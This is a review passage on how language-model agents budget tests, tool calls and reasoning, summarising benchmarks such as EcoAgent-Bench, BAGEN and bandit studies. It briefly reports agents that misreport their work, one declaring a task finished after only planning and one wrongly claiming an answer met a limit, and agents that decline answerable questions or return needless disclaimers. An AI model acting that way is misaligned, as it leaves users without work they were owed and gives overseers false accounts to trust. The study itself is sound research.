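The simple rule re-tests its best string a fixed number of times per round and uses the remaining measurements on strings that differ from it by one letter. The researchers chose the number of repeats that worked best on each set of values, which gave the rule an advantage over the agents. On the generated values, the best strings have such similar values that one reading often puts them in the wrong order, and one repeat per round works best. On GB1, the top strings' values are further apart, so repeats waste measurements at this noise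 level. The right share of repeats therefore varies, and an agent has to judge it from the results.

Three of the models repeated measurements far too often. They still repeated half or more of their measurements when the readings had no noise and repeating a measurement could add no information, so uncertainty about the readings can't explain this. Giving the models a running summary of past results changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points, but giving them a list of ten untested strings cut it sharply. On GB1, where DeepSeek had been testing only 2.4 different strings per campaign and Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.9, the list raised both models' final picks by more than three points. They had apparently been repeating tests because they couldn't come up with promising new ones.

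Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem. In 78% of campaigns on the generated values, it nominated a string it had measured only once, even though it sometimes wrote more than 16,000 tokens of reasoning before a single round. Karim and Keon replayed its campaigns, using the last round to re-test its leading strings. This recovered only about a quarter of what it had lost by choosing the wrong string, because four measurements can't check dozens of strings.

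### Finer than the task needs

In computer simulations, precision usually comes from a finer grid or shorter time steps, and doubling the resolution can require four or eight times as much computing. Cao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *SimulCost*, asked five models to choose such settings for 11 physics simulators, meeting a required accuracy with as little computing as possible. The models' first guesses were accurate enough 45% to 62% of the time, but the successful ones typically used two to six times as much computing as necessary. With up to ten attempts, success rose to between 66% and 81%, but this trial and error used, on average, 1.5 to 2.7 times as much computing as a plain scan through the possible settings.

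Some models chose very fine settings to be safe and then adjusted them in tiny steps. Others skipped the intermediate settings to save money and got inaccurate results. More reasoning made no significant difference for GPT-5, the newest of the five. Examples from past simulations helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet make better first guesses, but those guesses were much cheaper only when the examples included costs. This suggests that the model lacked information about what each setting costs, and a price list could provide some of it.

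An agent can also run too many experiments. In *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, from the British funding agency ARIA, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) had agents mix 40 ingredients into an alloy. Readings are noisy, but the score is based on the alloy's true quality and drops with every experiment after the fifteenth. When the agents could write their own code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but ran about 159 experiments per attempt, against about 35 for GPT-5.4. Gemini often wrote search programs that suited the problem but were too large for the budget, and many of them ran out of time. GPT-5.4 made small changes to its best mixture so far, and when it could also keep notes on strategy between attempts, it needed an average of 22.5 experiments.

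## Tools with a price list: EcoAgent-Bench

An agent often has to choose between a cheap source that may not hold the answer and an expensive one that probably does. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) contains 304 tasks built around this choice, each with a budget and a list of tools priced in abstract units.

| Tool | Price |
|---|---|
| Inspect a tool | 4 |
| Look for other tools | 8 |
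| Keyword search of local documents | 18 |
| Read a document | 22 |
| Broader web search | 70 |
| Research agent that searches repeatedly by itself | 260 |
| Ask a human on call | 520 |

The exact prices matter little. When the researchers multiplied or divided each price by a random factor of up to two, the cheaper route through each type of task always stayed cheaper.

### Two questions with opposite answers

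One task asks which comics brand a song on a 1977 album refers to, with a budget of 480. The answer, Marvel, isn't in the local documents, and only the research agent can find it. A script that goes straight to the research agent succeeds after spending 322, while one that sticks to cheap searches gives up after spending 82. GPT-5.4 tried local and web searches and gave up after spending 228. Its searches had left 252, too little for the research agent, which costs 260.

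Another task, with a budget of 90, is to identify who introduced a fourteenth-century notation system. The answer, John Kukuzelis, is in a local document, and the cheap script finds it for 82. The other script also gets the right answer but spends 364, so it fails. Even one web search and one document would cost 92.

Wu, Gong and colleagues define the utility of a run that costs $C$ under a budget $B$ as

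$$U = \begin{cases} R - \lambda C & \text{if the answer is right and } C \le B \\ -\lambda C & \text{if the answer is wrong and } C \le B \\ -\infty & \text{if } C > B \end{cases}$$

where $R$ is the reward for a right answer and $\lambda$ is how much each unit of cost counts. With $R = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.001$, for illustration, going straight to the research agent is worth 0.678 on the Marvel question, and GPT-5.4's attempt is worth −0.228. On the notation question, the cheap route is worth 0.918 and the expensive one minus infinity, although it would be worth 0.636 if there were no budget.

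A single overrun would make an agent's average utility minus infinity, so the main results use a simpler measure, strict success. To succeed, the agent must consult the evidence, respond correctly and stay within budget. With a budget of 90, an agent that spends 20 gets the same score as one that spends 89, if both meet the other two conditions.

### Why the average rewards overspending

Of the 304 tasks, 115 need the research agent and 72 need only a cheap search. Another 107 provide all the evidence, and the agent decides whether to use a cheap model or one that costs eight times as much to answer. The last ten rest on a false premise, and the agent should look at the evidence and then decline to answer.

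The research-first script passes all 222 tasks in the families where spending more can be right, and 10 of the 82 where the agent should save. That gives it an average of 232/304, or 76.3%, with no judgement at all. To expose such policies, the benchmark also reports economic consistency, the worse of the two group scores:

$$\text{Econ} = \min(\text{Up}, \text{Save})$$

"Up" is the success rate on the 222 tasks and "Save" the rate on the 82. The script's economic consistency is only 12.2%.

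The cheap model is good enough in 53 of the Up group's tasks, so the group is not a pure test of spending more. The budget in those tasks also covers the expensive model, so a script that always picks it passes them anyway. If those tasks counted as failures, the research-first script's average would fall to 59%.

| Agent | Up | Save | Average | Economic consistency | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
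| Claude Sonnet | 30% | 7% | 24.0% | 7.3% | 207 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 6% | 17.4% | 6.1% | 268 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 5% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 97 |
| Research-first script | 100% | 12% | 76.3% | 12.2% | 335 |
| Cheap-first script | 24% | 34% | 26.6% | 23.9% | 71 |

The scripts receive the correct answer as soon as they use a tool that leads to it, so they are there to check the scoring rather than to be compared with the models. Even with this advantage, none of the four scripts did well on both groups. One that plans around its budget scored 50% on Up and 22% on Save.

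### Too many searches, or none

Sonnet went over budget on 74% of the cheap questions and Gemini on 99%. They overspent by running a few more searches, or reading a few more documents, than they could afford, not by using the research agent. In a further set of runs on these questions with a budget of 90, Sonnet never used the research agent and Gemini used it once, yet they spent 122 and 116 on average.

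GPT-5.4 had the opposite problem. It spent the least per task but about 2,500 units per success, compared with about 860 for Sonnet. On the 115 questions that needed the research agent, it declined to answer 45 times and never bought the research. On the cheap questions, it often guessed from memory, and only 25% of its answers were right.

A larger budget barely changed this. Wu, Gong and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 budgets of 202, 370 and 644 on the research questions, where the route to the answer costs about 322. It used the research agent on none, one and three of the 115 questions, respectively. In at least 64% of runs it used no tools. This is premature commitment, because the two larger budgets covered the evidence it was missing.

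By contrast, all three models spent more on the same cheap questions as the budget grew. Gemini's use of the research agent rose from 1 to 14 of the 72 questions. The results come from one run per task. A human reviewer disagreed with the grading model on 8 of 96 answers, each time because the model had accepted a wrong answer.

Four other agents, which worked on files through a command line, did much better, with economic consistency ranging from 44.6% to 53.6%. The best, Claude Code with Opus 4.8, scored 54% on Up and 96% on Save. However, these agents saw a different price list, and the software did not record which priced actions they took. It estimated their costs afterwards from running time and the number of files they changed. No run reached the limit on that estimate, so success here means only a correct response, and the results don't show whether Opus completed the Save tasks at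 low cost.

### Was the search needed?

EcoAgent-Bench labels each question in advance with the tool it needs, but which tool a model needs also depends on what it already knows. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, ran seven models on the same questions without a tool, with a compulsory tool, and with a free choice. The difference between the first two scores shows how much the tool helped on each question. The results for GPT-5.5 are below, with the share of questions on which it used the tool in brackets.

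| Task | No tool | Always | Own choice | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing people and things (web search) | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| Short factual questions (web search) | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 (49%) | 0.76 (11%) |
| Multiplication (calculator) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 (66%) | 1.00 (1%) |

In the first task, GPT-5.5 searched about as often as it should have but gained nothing, so it was searching on the wrong questions. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, described 150 subjects very accurately without searching, but requiring it to search made 48 of those descriptions worse. Searching improved its descriptions of 154 of the 350 subjects it had described less accurately.

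The last column is too demanding a standard, because it uses the better of two answers, chosen after seeing both. GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run, so part of the gap is luck, which regret should exclude. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) handles this by separating avoidable waste, such as fetching the same unchanged file twice, from detours that may have been reasonable at the time, such as looking up something the agent never uses.

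Just having a tool available can also make a model do worse. In *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026), offering six models a related but unnecessary tool cut the share of questions they answered from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4% but used the tool in only 7.8% of trials, so counting unnecessary calls would miss most of the drop.

### Forecasting the bill

EcoAgent-Bench's tools have fixed prices, but an agent seldom knows how many steps a task will take. To find out whether models can predict this, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, recorded complete runs with no budget limit. They then replayed each run up to successive points and asked the same model how much more it would need to finish. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. If the run had succeeded and the true remaining cost $R$ was within the range from $l$ to $h$, the score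 was

$$S = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{h - l}{R}\right)$$

A forecast range scored zero if it did not contain the true value. For example, if 1,000 tokens remained, a forecast of 800 to 1,200 would score 0.6, and one of 500 to 900 would score zero.

Lin and colleagues tested five models on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. Models that were better at a task were not much better at forecasting its cost. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 71.9% of the software repairs, but its predicted cost ranges contained the true cost only 30.3% of the time. GPT-5.2 Instant completed 57.8% of the repairs, and its ranges contained the true cost 44.3% of the time.

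The models were also slow to recognise failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Even so, stopping each run at the first forecast of "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether that is a good trade depends on the value of a finished task and on how many extra tokens it takes to ask for a forecast at every turn, which the replays don't count.

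After training on examples, a small model could tell feasible tasks from impossible ones with about 90% accuracy, up from 25.5%. Forecasting the cost was harder, and even after further training with reinforcement learning, the model's predicted ranges contained the true cost only 47% of the time.

### When to stop adding tools

Someone also has to decide how many tools to give the agent. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, start with a list of tools ranked by how relevant they look, and choose how far down the list to go before the agent begins. If $A$ is the set of tools supplied and $G$ the set the task requires, the payoff is

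$$U(A) = \mathbf{1}\{G \subseteq A\} - \lambda \sum_{j \in A} c_j$$

The first term is 1 if the agent has everything it needs and 0 otherwise, and $c_j$ is the cost of tool $j$. A one-step rule adds the next tool if that tool raises the chance of a complete set by at least $\lambda c_j$. With $\lambda$ at 0.12, a tool that costs 1 must raise that chance by at least 12 percentage points to be added.

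This rule can stop too early. If the task needs two more tools, each costing 1, adding one does not complete the set, so the rule stops, even though adding both would gain 1 for a cost of 0.24. The myopic agent made the same mistake when it gave up after one negative assay. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their rule to compare stopping now with the best longer list.

On simulated customer-service tasks with equal tool costs, the trained rule had an average payoff of 0.400, compared with at most 0.300 for supplying the same number of tools every time and 0.513 for the best stopping point on each task. An agent then completed 67% of the tasks with an average of 4.4 tools and 58% with all seven, though the difference may be due to chance. The rule is applied before any tool returns a result, so these figures do not show how well a model itself decides when to stop.

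A rule for deciding when to search can save tokens and still do worse overall than always searching. One rule in *SearchHorizonBench* (2026) has the model answer a question twice from its own reasoning and search only if the answers differ. Skipping searches saved 3,451 tokens per question compared with always searching, but the two attempts used 2,210, leaving a net saving of 1,241. The success rate also fell by 1.87 percentage points. If a thousand tokens are worth half a percentage point of success, the net saving is worth 0.62 points, so the rule does 1.25 points worse overall.

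### Clearer instructions

Agents may spend badly because nobody has told them clearly enough what to do. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested this with a search tool that sometimes returned irrelevant paragraphs. When the tool kept failing, the models judged its results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most kept searching. On 284 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless. It chose to answer only one of these questions at that point, but got 114 right when the researchers made it answer.

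The original prompt mentioned neither a limit on searches nor a penalty for leaving a question unanswered, so carrying on was not obviously foolish. But telling the models more helped only partly:

- With a stated budget of eight actions, the three smallest models mostly answered on the last one. When the budget doubled, they waited until the sixteenth and did no better.
- With the instruction to answer after five useless results in a row, only two of the four open models stopped in line with the evidence, and only partly.
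- With a stated price per search, the small models still waited for the deadline. Haiku answered almost every question, whatever it had found.

All four open models and Haiku succeeded more often when software enforced the five-result rule by leaving the agent no option except to answer. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that partly followed the evidence when deciding to stop without this software. Even so, enforcing the rule raised its success rate from 40% to 51% when the tool failed throughout.

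*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) compared telling an agent its budget with a placebo, an irrelevant sentence of similar length. An open coding model, Qwen3-coder-30B, repaired 73.5% of faulty programs with no effective limit and 53.5% under a token cap that allowed about two attempts. Announcing the cap raised the repair rate to 57.9%, but the placebo raised it to 60.7%, so the gain from the announcement doesn't show that knowing the budget helped. The model had little to plan with only about two attempts, so knowing the budget may matter more on longer tasks.

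Training seems more promising than wording. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) reports that training small models with rewards tied to the budget made them more likely to succeed within it. But when the budget limited calls to outside software, the number of calls still depended more on the task's difficulty than on the limit.

### Newer models

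The models tested on EcoAgent-Bench are well behind the current ones. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) had 12 models, including several of the latest, buy data with real digital currency. All three researchers work for BlockRun, which runs the gateway the benchmark uses to access the models. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon did best, each failing only one of the 80 payment tasks, and none of them made a payment or budget error. Seven of the 12 models passed all 27 tasks about buying data on a limited budget. The best current models can evidently keep to a budget, which Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro often failed to do.

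Newer models don't necessarily spend well, though. When sellers asked for a second payment for data the agent already had, Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine times and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine times. EcoAgent-Bench has no matched groups of questions where cheap evidence is and isn't enough, so it cannot show whether the best models pay for more evidence at the right times.

Models that spent the same amount could also get very different results. On one of the benchmark's 76 research questions, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each spent the full 3-cent budget on three web searches, but Sol scored 100 out of 100 and Luna scored zero. Data was a small part of the cost for Fable 5.2, the strongest model on these questions. It spent an average of 0.7 cents per question on data, while running the model cost $2.20.

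## Thinking instead of testing, and settling too soon

Fable 5.2 spent far more on running its model than on data. An agent that does this needs a rule for when to stop thinking, as well as one for when to stop testing.

### What a minute of thought is worth

Russell and Wefald (1991), in *Principles of Metareasoning*, set out the standard theory, which treats a step of reasoning as an action with a price. The value of a computation $c$ is how much it is expected to improve the agent's decision, minus its cost. Looking one step ahead, that is

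$$\mathrm{VOC}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{b'}\big[V(b')\big] - V(b) - \mathrm{cost}(c)$$

where $b$ is what the agent believes now, $b'$ what it will believe after the computation, and $V$ the expected payoff of its best action. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act. The formula has the same form as the net value of a test. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) draws the connection to Howard's work on the value of information, with the difference that this information comes from inside the agent.

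The compound from the drug example has a 0.3 chance of being active, earns 100 if it is and loses 50 if it isn't. The agent can run the 80% assay once, for 2. It can also spend 1 on a minute of reasoning about the compound's structure, which gives the right answer 60% of the time. Errors in the reasoning and the assay are independent.

| Plan | Expected payoff | After costs |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the compound at once | 0 | 0 |
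| Think, then decide | 4 | 3 |
| Run the assay, then decide | 17 | 15 |
| Think, run the assay, then decide | 17 | 14 |

The minute of thought would be worthwhile if there were no assay, but with the assay available it is worth nothing, because the agent should buy the assay and follow the result whatever it concludes from its reasoning. Thinking first and then running the assay wastes only 1, but thinking and then skipping the assay gives up 12. If the assay cost 20 instead, the agent should think for a minute and act on its conclusion.

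An agent has to think to estimate these values. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the full definition, which also counts what the agent could gain from further computations, so it has the same look-ahead problem as a sequence of tests. Russell and Wefald acknowledged that an exact solution is intractable, and later work has mostly used one-step approximations like the formula above.

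### The overthinking score

In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for agents that think when they should test. They had 19 models repair real bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems in open-source Python projects. The agent can read files, edit them and run code, so it can often test a guess in a single step. The number of trajectories, or complete records of a run, is given as 4,018 in the abstract and 3,908 in the results section.

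Cuadron and colleagues describe three patterns. In analysis paralysis, the agent keeps planning and does little. One agent asked to add a simple option wrote 20 planning steps and then declared the task finished. In rogue actions, the agent issues several dependent commands at once, without waiting to see whether the first worked. In premature disengagement, it ends the task without checking, because it is sure of its fix or has decided it can't find one. One agent gave up after a single "file not found" error.

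The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each trajectory without being told whether the repair had worked, and gave it an overthinking score from 0 to 10. All three patterns raise the score, although only analysis paralysis is a case of thinking too long. An agent that quits after one error may have thought very little. The judge's instructions also assigned a 0 to an agent that applied the same failed fix three times, because it waited for the result each time. The score therefore measures whether an agent keeps interacting with its environment, and is a poor measure of whether its tests were worth running.

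Four experts scored 20 trajectories to check the judge. Cuadron and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.8 between the experts' scores and the judge's, and plot it with the average scores of four models. If they calculated the correlation from those four averages, the experts and the judge disagreed only on the order of two neighbouring models, and a random ranking would agree at least that well one time in six. The experts also gave much higher scores, about 3 to 9, compared with the judge's 0 to 4.

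Models with higher scores repaired fewer bugs. Each additional point on the score was associated with a success rate 7.9 percentage points lower among reasoning models and 15.9 percentage points lower among other models. But these regressions compare the averages of about 15 models, not individual runs, so weak models that both scored high and failed often would be enough to produce this pattern.

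OpenAI's o1 had a lower average overthinking score with its reasoning effort set to high (2.43) than with it set to low (2.77), and it repaired more bugs (29.1% compared with 21.0%). This doesn't fit the idea that long reasoning is the problem. Giving o1 a structured format for its commands then raised its repair rate to 47.7% and lowered its overthinking score to 1.05, but the format may have just stopped it from bundling commands together, without changing how much it thought.

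The most useful result comes from running o1 several times on the same bug at low effort and keeping the run with the lowest score.

| Method | Bugs repaired | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One run, low effort | 21% | $400 |
| Best-scoring of two, low effort | 27.3% | $800 |
| Best-scoring of three, low effort | 30.3% | $1,200 |
| One run, high effort | 29.1% | $1,400 |

Always choosing the better of the two runs would have repaired 32% of the bugs, so choosing by score achieved more than half of the possible gain. The low-effort percentages match whole numbers of bugs out of 99 or 100, so the second run added only about six repairs. The costs also exclude the judge, since $800 is exactly the price of two runs.

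This comparison holds the model and the bug constant, so neither can explain why low-scoring runs did better. It still doesn't show that thinking caused the failures. A stuck agent may give up, which raises its score, but it would probably have failed anyway.

### Does long thinking cause failure?

A hard bug can make an agent both work longer and fail. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) tested this with 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents on the same 500 bugs. Every agent took 14% to 112% more steps when it failed than when it succeeded. But when the researchers compared different agents on the same bug, those that repaired it took 44.0 steps on average, and those that failed took 39.6. This comparison controls for bug difficulty, but it mixes strong and weak agents and counts steps rather than words of reasoning. Still, it shows that a long run is weak evidence of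 failure.

How the agents used their steps was more informative. Agents that read more code before their first edit repaired more bugs, and so did agents that used more of their steps for checking, though one agent repaired 78% with almost no checks. Agents also kept to their habits. Claude 3 Opus, for example, started editing immediately whether the repair was simple or complex.

*CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate a computer, shows that comparing different models can be misleading about the effect of reasoning. Across ten models, those that wrote more reasoning per round passed fewer tasks, with a correlation of −0.70. But raising each model's effort setting from low to high improved five of the ten, made no significant difference to four and harmed one. That model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell from 13.5% to 3.0% because it got into repetitive loops of reasoning that used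 up its steps. Overthinking therefore caused failures in one model, but it can't explain the overall correlation.

Zeng and colleagues ran a more direct test by deleting parts of Kimi-K3's reasoning while it worked as an agent. At each turn, a second model marked passages that only repeated known information or padded the text, and the software removed them before the agent chose its action.

| Reasoning deleted | Software repairs completed | Tool-use tasks completed |
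|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 65.0% |
| Repetition and padding (41% and 46% of the text) | 89.5% | 62.3% |
| All | 73.0% | 56.0% |

Over 40% of the reasoning contributed little to the agent's choices, but the rest clearly mattered. The test doesn't show that Kimi-K3 could have avoided writing the deleted passages, because they were in its context when it wrote the remaining ones.

They also varied Kimi-K3's effort setting. Raising it from low to high increased the success rate from 69.7% to 78.4%. Going from high to maximum used another 0.80 million tokens and brought no measurable gain, and 81% of those tokens went to tasks whose outcome didn't change. By the theory of the value of computation, the maximum setting was wasteful on average if tokens cost anything at all. Yet the judge marked only about a third of the reasoning at that setting as waste, so reasoning can look useful without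 changing the result.

### Newer models think more and test more

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, found that newer models run more tests at higher reasoning effort, which suggests that reasoning does not crowd out testing in these models. On software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort setting, raising the effort from lowest to highest increased its average number of turns from 14.7 to 28.4 and its cost from $0.27 to $1.24. The agents also devoted more of their effort to checking their own work. All of this extra work was unnecessary, since the lowest setting had already solved the same tasks.

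Turning reasoning off did not reliably save money either. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every reasoning setting, it ran far more tests with no reasoning than with a little, averaging 21.5 turns instead of 5.4, and cost 4.6 times as much.

Thinking and feedback can also add to each other. *SWE-Test* (2026), a software-security benchmark, tested the open model GLM-5.1 with each combination of the two, making 60 attempts per combination.

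| Effort | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.7% | 25.0% |
| High | 18.3% | 38.3% |

High effort with feedback gave the best result. Low effort with feedback did better than high effort without it, but by only four successes, which could be chance.

It is harder to know in advance how much thought a task needs. When Sun and colleagues let models choose their own effort from the task description, their choices were not consistently better than random ones. A simple fixed procedure worked better. It starts at the lowest effort and retries at the highest only if an outside check finds the first answer wrong. On a set of command-line tasks, Sol succeeded 88.6% of the time with this procedure, compared with 83.0% when it always used the highest effort, and the procedure cost 17.4% less. Part of the gain comes from having a second attempt, and the procedure depends on an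 accurate check. In one task, Sol's highest-effort run wrongly reported that its answer met a numerical limit, while its low-effort run passed.

### Locking on to one option

An agent can also stop testing too early, regardless of how much it thinks. Researchers study this with bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. Each choice yields a payoff, and the agent can learn about an option only by choosing it.

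In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 search two planets for gold, in 200 runs of 100 trials for each condition. In one version, both planets yielded gold 25% of the time. With the models' output set to be as predictable as possible, 80% or more of the visits went to one planet in at least 90% of runs. After finding nothing, the models switched planets only 3% to 9% of the time. This didn't reduce the gold they found, because the planets were equally good, but an agent that has hardly visited the second planet can't know that.

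In the other version, Planet X gave gold 75% of the time and Planet Y 25%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini found gold about 73 and 74 times in 100, close to the 75 they could expect from always choosing X. But the models almost always tried X first, and Wang and colleagues didn't run a version in which Y was the better planet, so these scores don't show whether the models would have found Y if it had been better. Making Gemini's output more random didn't help it explore sensibly. At the most random setting, it found gold only 50 times in 100.

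Those models could reply with only a single character, so they had no room to reason. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) let its agents reason. An agent had to pass each of 50 arithmetic questions to one of two helpers. Helper A was right 60% of the time and helper B 50%. The prompt included each helper's record and a reminder that a helper with few attempts might be underexplored. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 often sent almost every question to the same helper, either A or B.

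Choi and colleagues compared the models with a standard exploring algorithm, called UCB for "upper confidence bound". At round $t$, it picks the option with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_i}}$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is option $i$'s success rate so far and $n_i$ is how often the agent has tried it. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks each time the agent tries the option and grows slowly while the agent ignores it.

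Suppose A has failed its only question and B has answered five of nine correctly. An agent that simply follows the record picks B and never goes back to A, because A's recorded success rate stays at 0 and B's can never fall that low. With its bonus, UCB gives A a score of 0 + 1.52 and B a score of 0.56 + 0.51 = 1.07, so it tries A again. If an agent that follows the record starts by trying each helper once, A fails and B succeeds in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of runs, so the agent would keep choosing the worse helper permanently in at least that share of runs.

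Choi and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B increasing amounts of support to find out whether the models lacked the idea or couldn't carry it out. In this test, one helper was right 60% of the time and the other 40%. "Locked on" means choosing the worse helper in most of the last ten rounds, and regret is the expected number of correct answers lost.

| Who decides | Locked on to the worse helper | Regret |
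|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 50.0% | 20.0 |
| Qwen with the UCB formula | 23.3% | 13.5 |
| Qwen with UCB scores from a calculator | 0% | 9.9 |
| UCB alone | 0% | 9.8 |

(A regret of 20 means the model passed about 100 questions to the worse helper, so these runs must have been longer than 50 rounds.) Knowing the formula removed about half of the lock-in, and having the arithmetic done for it removed the rest. As in Battleship, a weak model could act on good numbers that it couldn't produce itself.

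Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, found that models explored less when the options had informative names. This helped when the names matched the payoffs and hurt badly when they didn't. An agent choosing between reagents or training methods nearly always sees informative names, so it may settle on an option before running any tests.

### When settling is premature

Settling on one option is a mistake only if another test would have gained more than it used up. By the power formula used for causal experiments, an agent needs about 400 questions per helper to reliably tell one that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 50% of the time. An agent with 50 questions in total will often pick the wrong helper, whatever its policy, and will lose at most five correct answers on average. UCB is a useful comparison but not the best policy for such a short game. Neither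 study computed the best policy, though with only two options this can be done exactly by planning backwards from the last round.

Some of the lock-in is clearly a mistake, though. When helper A was right 10% of the time and helper B 50%, Qwen2.5-7B often gave A nearly all of the questions. Asking each helper about 17 questions would have been enough to tell them apart, and staying with A could mean 20 fewer correct answers over 50 questions.

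An agent that settles early may still be right. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 research questions and compared its internal states partway through. When the states were similar across runs, the runs tended to have similar lengths, a sign that the agent had settled on an approach. But the states were about as similar on questions that it answered correctly as on ones that it consistently got wrong. They conclude that their measure detects stability and cannot by itself show that a commitment was premature.

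Settling too soon is easier to judge when the world changes after the agent has stopped looking. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, put agents in a grid where they could use energy to see further or to reveal hidden squares. The conditions changed every 25 steps, but models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did most of their looking at the start and then mainly moved. Some held on to early guesses about the hidden rules, and the best model reached the exit in only half of the games on the smallest grid. Some models gathered too little information and others too much.

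All the models in these bandit and grid experiments are older than current ones, and GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the older two. In Karim and Keon's protein search, which included newer models, agents also repeated measurements too often or too rarely.

### Too much thought and too few tests

The second row of the compound table, "think, then decide", combines both faults. The agent spends a minute on unnecessary thought and skips the assay it needs. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes real cases. One model reasoned about whether it could reach an online document, wrongly concluded that it couldn't, and returned a disclaimer without searching. In another case, the model did a calculation in its reasoning and got it wrong, although with thinking turned off it had used the code tool and got it right. These selected examples don't show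 how common the problem is, but Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same combination in the protein search, where it reasoned at great length and made few repeat measurements.

Limiting an agent's thinking would therefore cut its costs without necessarily making it test more. GPT-5.4 gave up on paid research in EcoAgent-Bench after spending very little, and Llama asked nearly all of its Battleship questions but learned little from them. Neither would have done better with a shorter chain of thought. These agents need a way to judge whether more thinking or another test would help more, and a separate controller may be able to provide it. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) compared two ways of directing the same models on long tasks with the same budget. Either the agent decided how to proceed as it worked, or a dedicated process assessed the state of the task and decided what to do next. The dedicated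 process did better in every matched comparison, and its advantage grew with the budget.

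## Gene and molecule screens: do agents use their results?

An agent wastes even a well-chosen experiment if it ignores the result. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether language-model agents ignore results when they search for genes with a particular effect. Most of the evidence comes from replaying completed laboratory experiments.

### Replaying a finished screen

In a CRISPR screen, biologists use gene editing to turn single genes down or up in separate cells, and measure an effect such as how much of an immune signal the cells produce. Humans have about 19,000 protein-coding genes, and often only a few per cent are hits, meaning that changing the gene has an effect above some threshold. Once a laboratory has recorded a result for every gene, researchers can replay the screen to test an agent. The agent names a batch of genes, and software reveals the recorded results for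 only those genes before the agent names the next batch. The agent's score is the number of hits it finds with a fixed number of tests.

Replays are cheap, so researchers can run them many times and compare the agent with random choice. If 654 of 18,000 genes are hits, testing 640 genes at random should find about 23. But in a replay, no assay fails and testing a gene gives the same result every time. The agent also gains nothing by stopping early, so replays measure how well it chooses its next test but not how well it decides when to stop.

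*BioDiscoveryAgent* (Roohani, Lee and colleagues, 2024) had a language model choose 128 genes to test in each of five rounds, with a prompt that described the experiment and listed earlier results. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent found on average 21% more hits than the classical algorithms over six screens. Most of that gain came from a screen of engineered immune cells, where it found 88% more hits than the best algorithm. The data from that screen was unpublished, so the model can't have memorised it. On the other five screens, the agent's average advantage was only about 4%.

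### The classical competitor

The classical algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, a way of finding the best of many candidates with few tests. A statistical model predicts the result for every untested candidate and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. An acquisition rule uses both to choose the next test, and the model updates after each result. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes this model as the current "state of belief" about the system.

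The usual model is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar candidates give similar results. Suppose that before any tests, every gene has an expected effect of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The agent tests gene A and measures an effect $y_A$ without error. If gene B's effect has a correlation of $\rho$ with A's, the model now predicts

$$\mu_B = \rho\, y_A, \qquad \sigma_B = \sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

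where $\mu_B$ is the expected effect of B and $\sigma_B$ its remaining uncertainty. A common acquisition rule is a version of UCB, the exploring algorithm from the bandit experiments. Here it picks the candidate with the highest $\mu + \kappa\sigma$, where $\kappa$ sets the size of the bonus for uncertainty. The table uses $\kappa = 1$ and adds a gene C that has little in common with A.

| Result for A | Score of B (correlation 0.8) | Score of C (correlation 0.1) | Next test |
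|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 | 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 | B |
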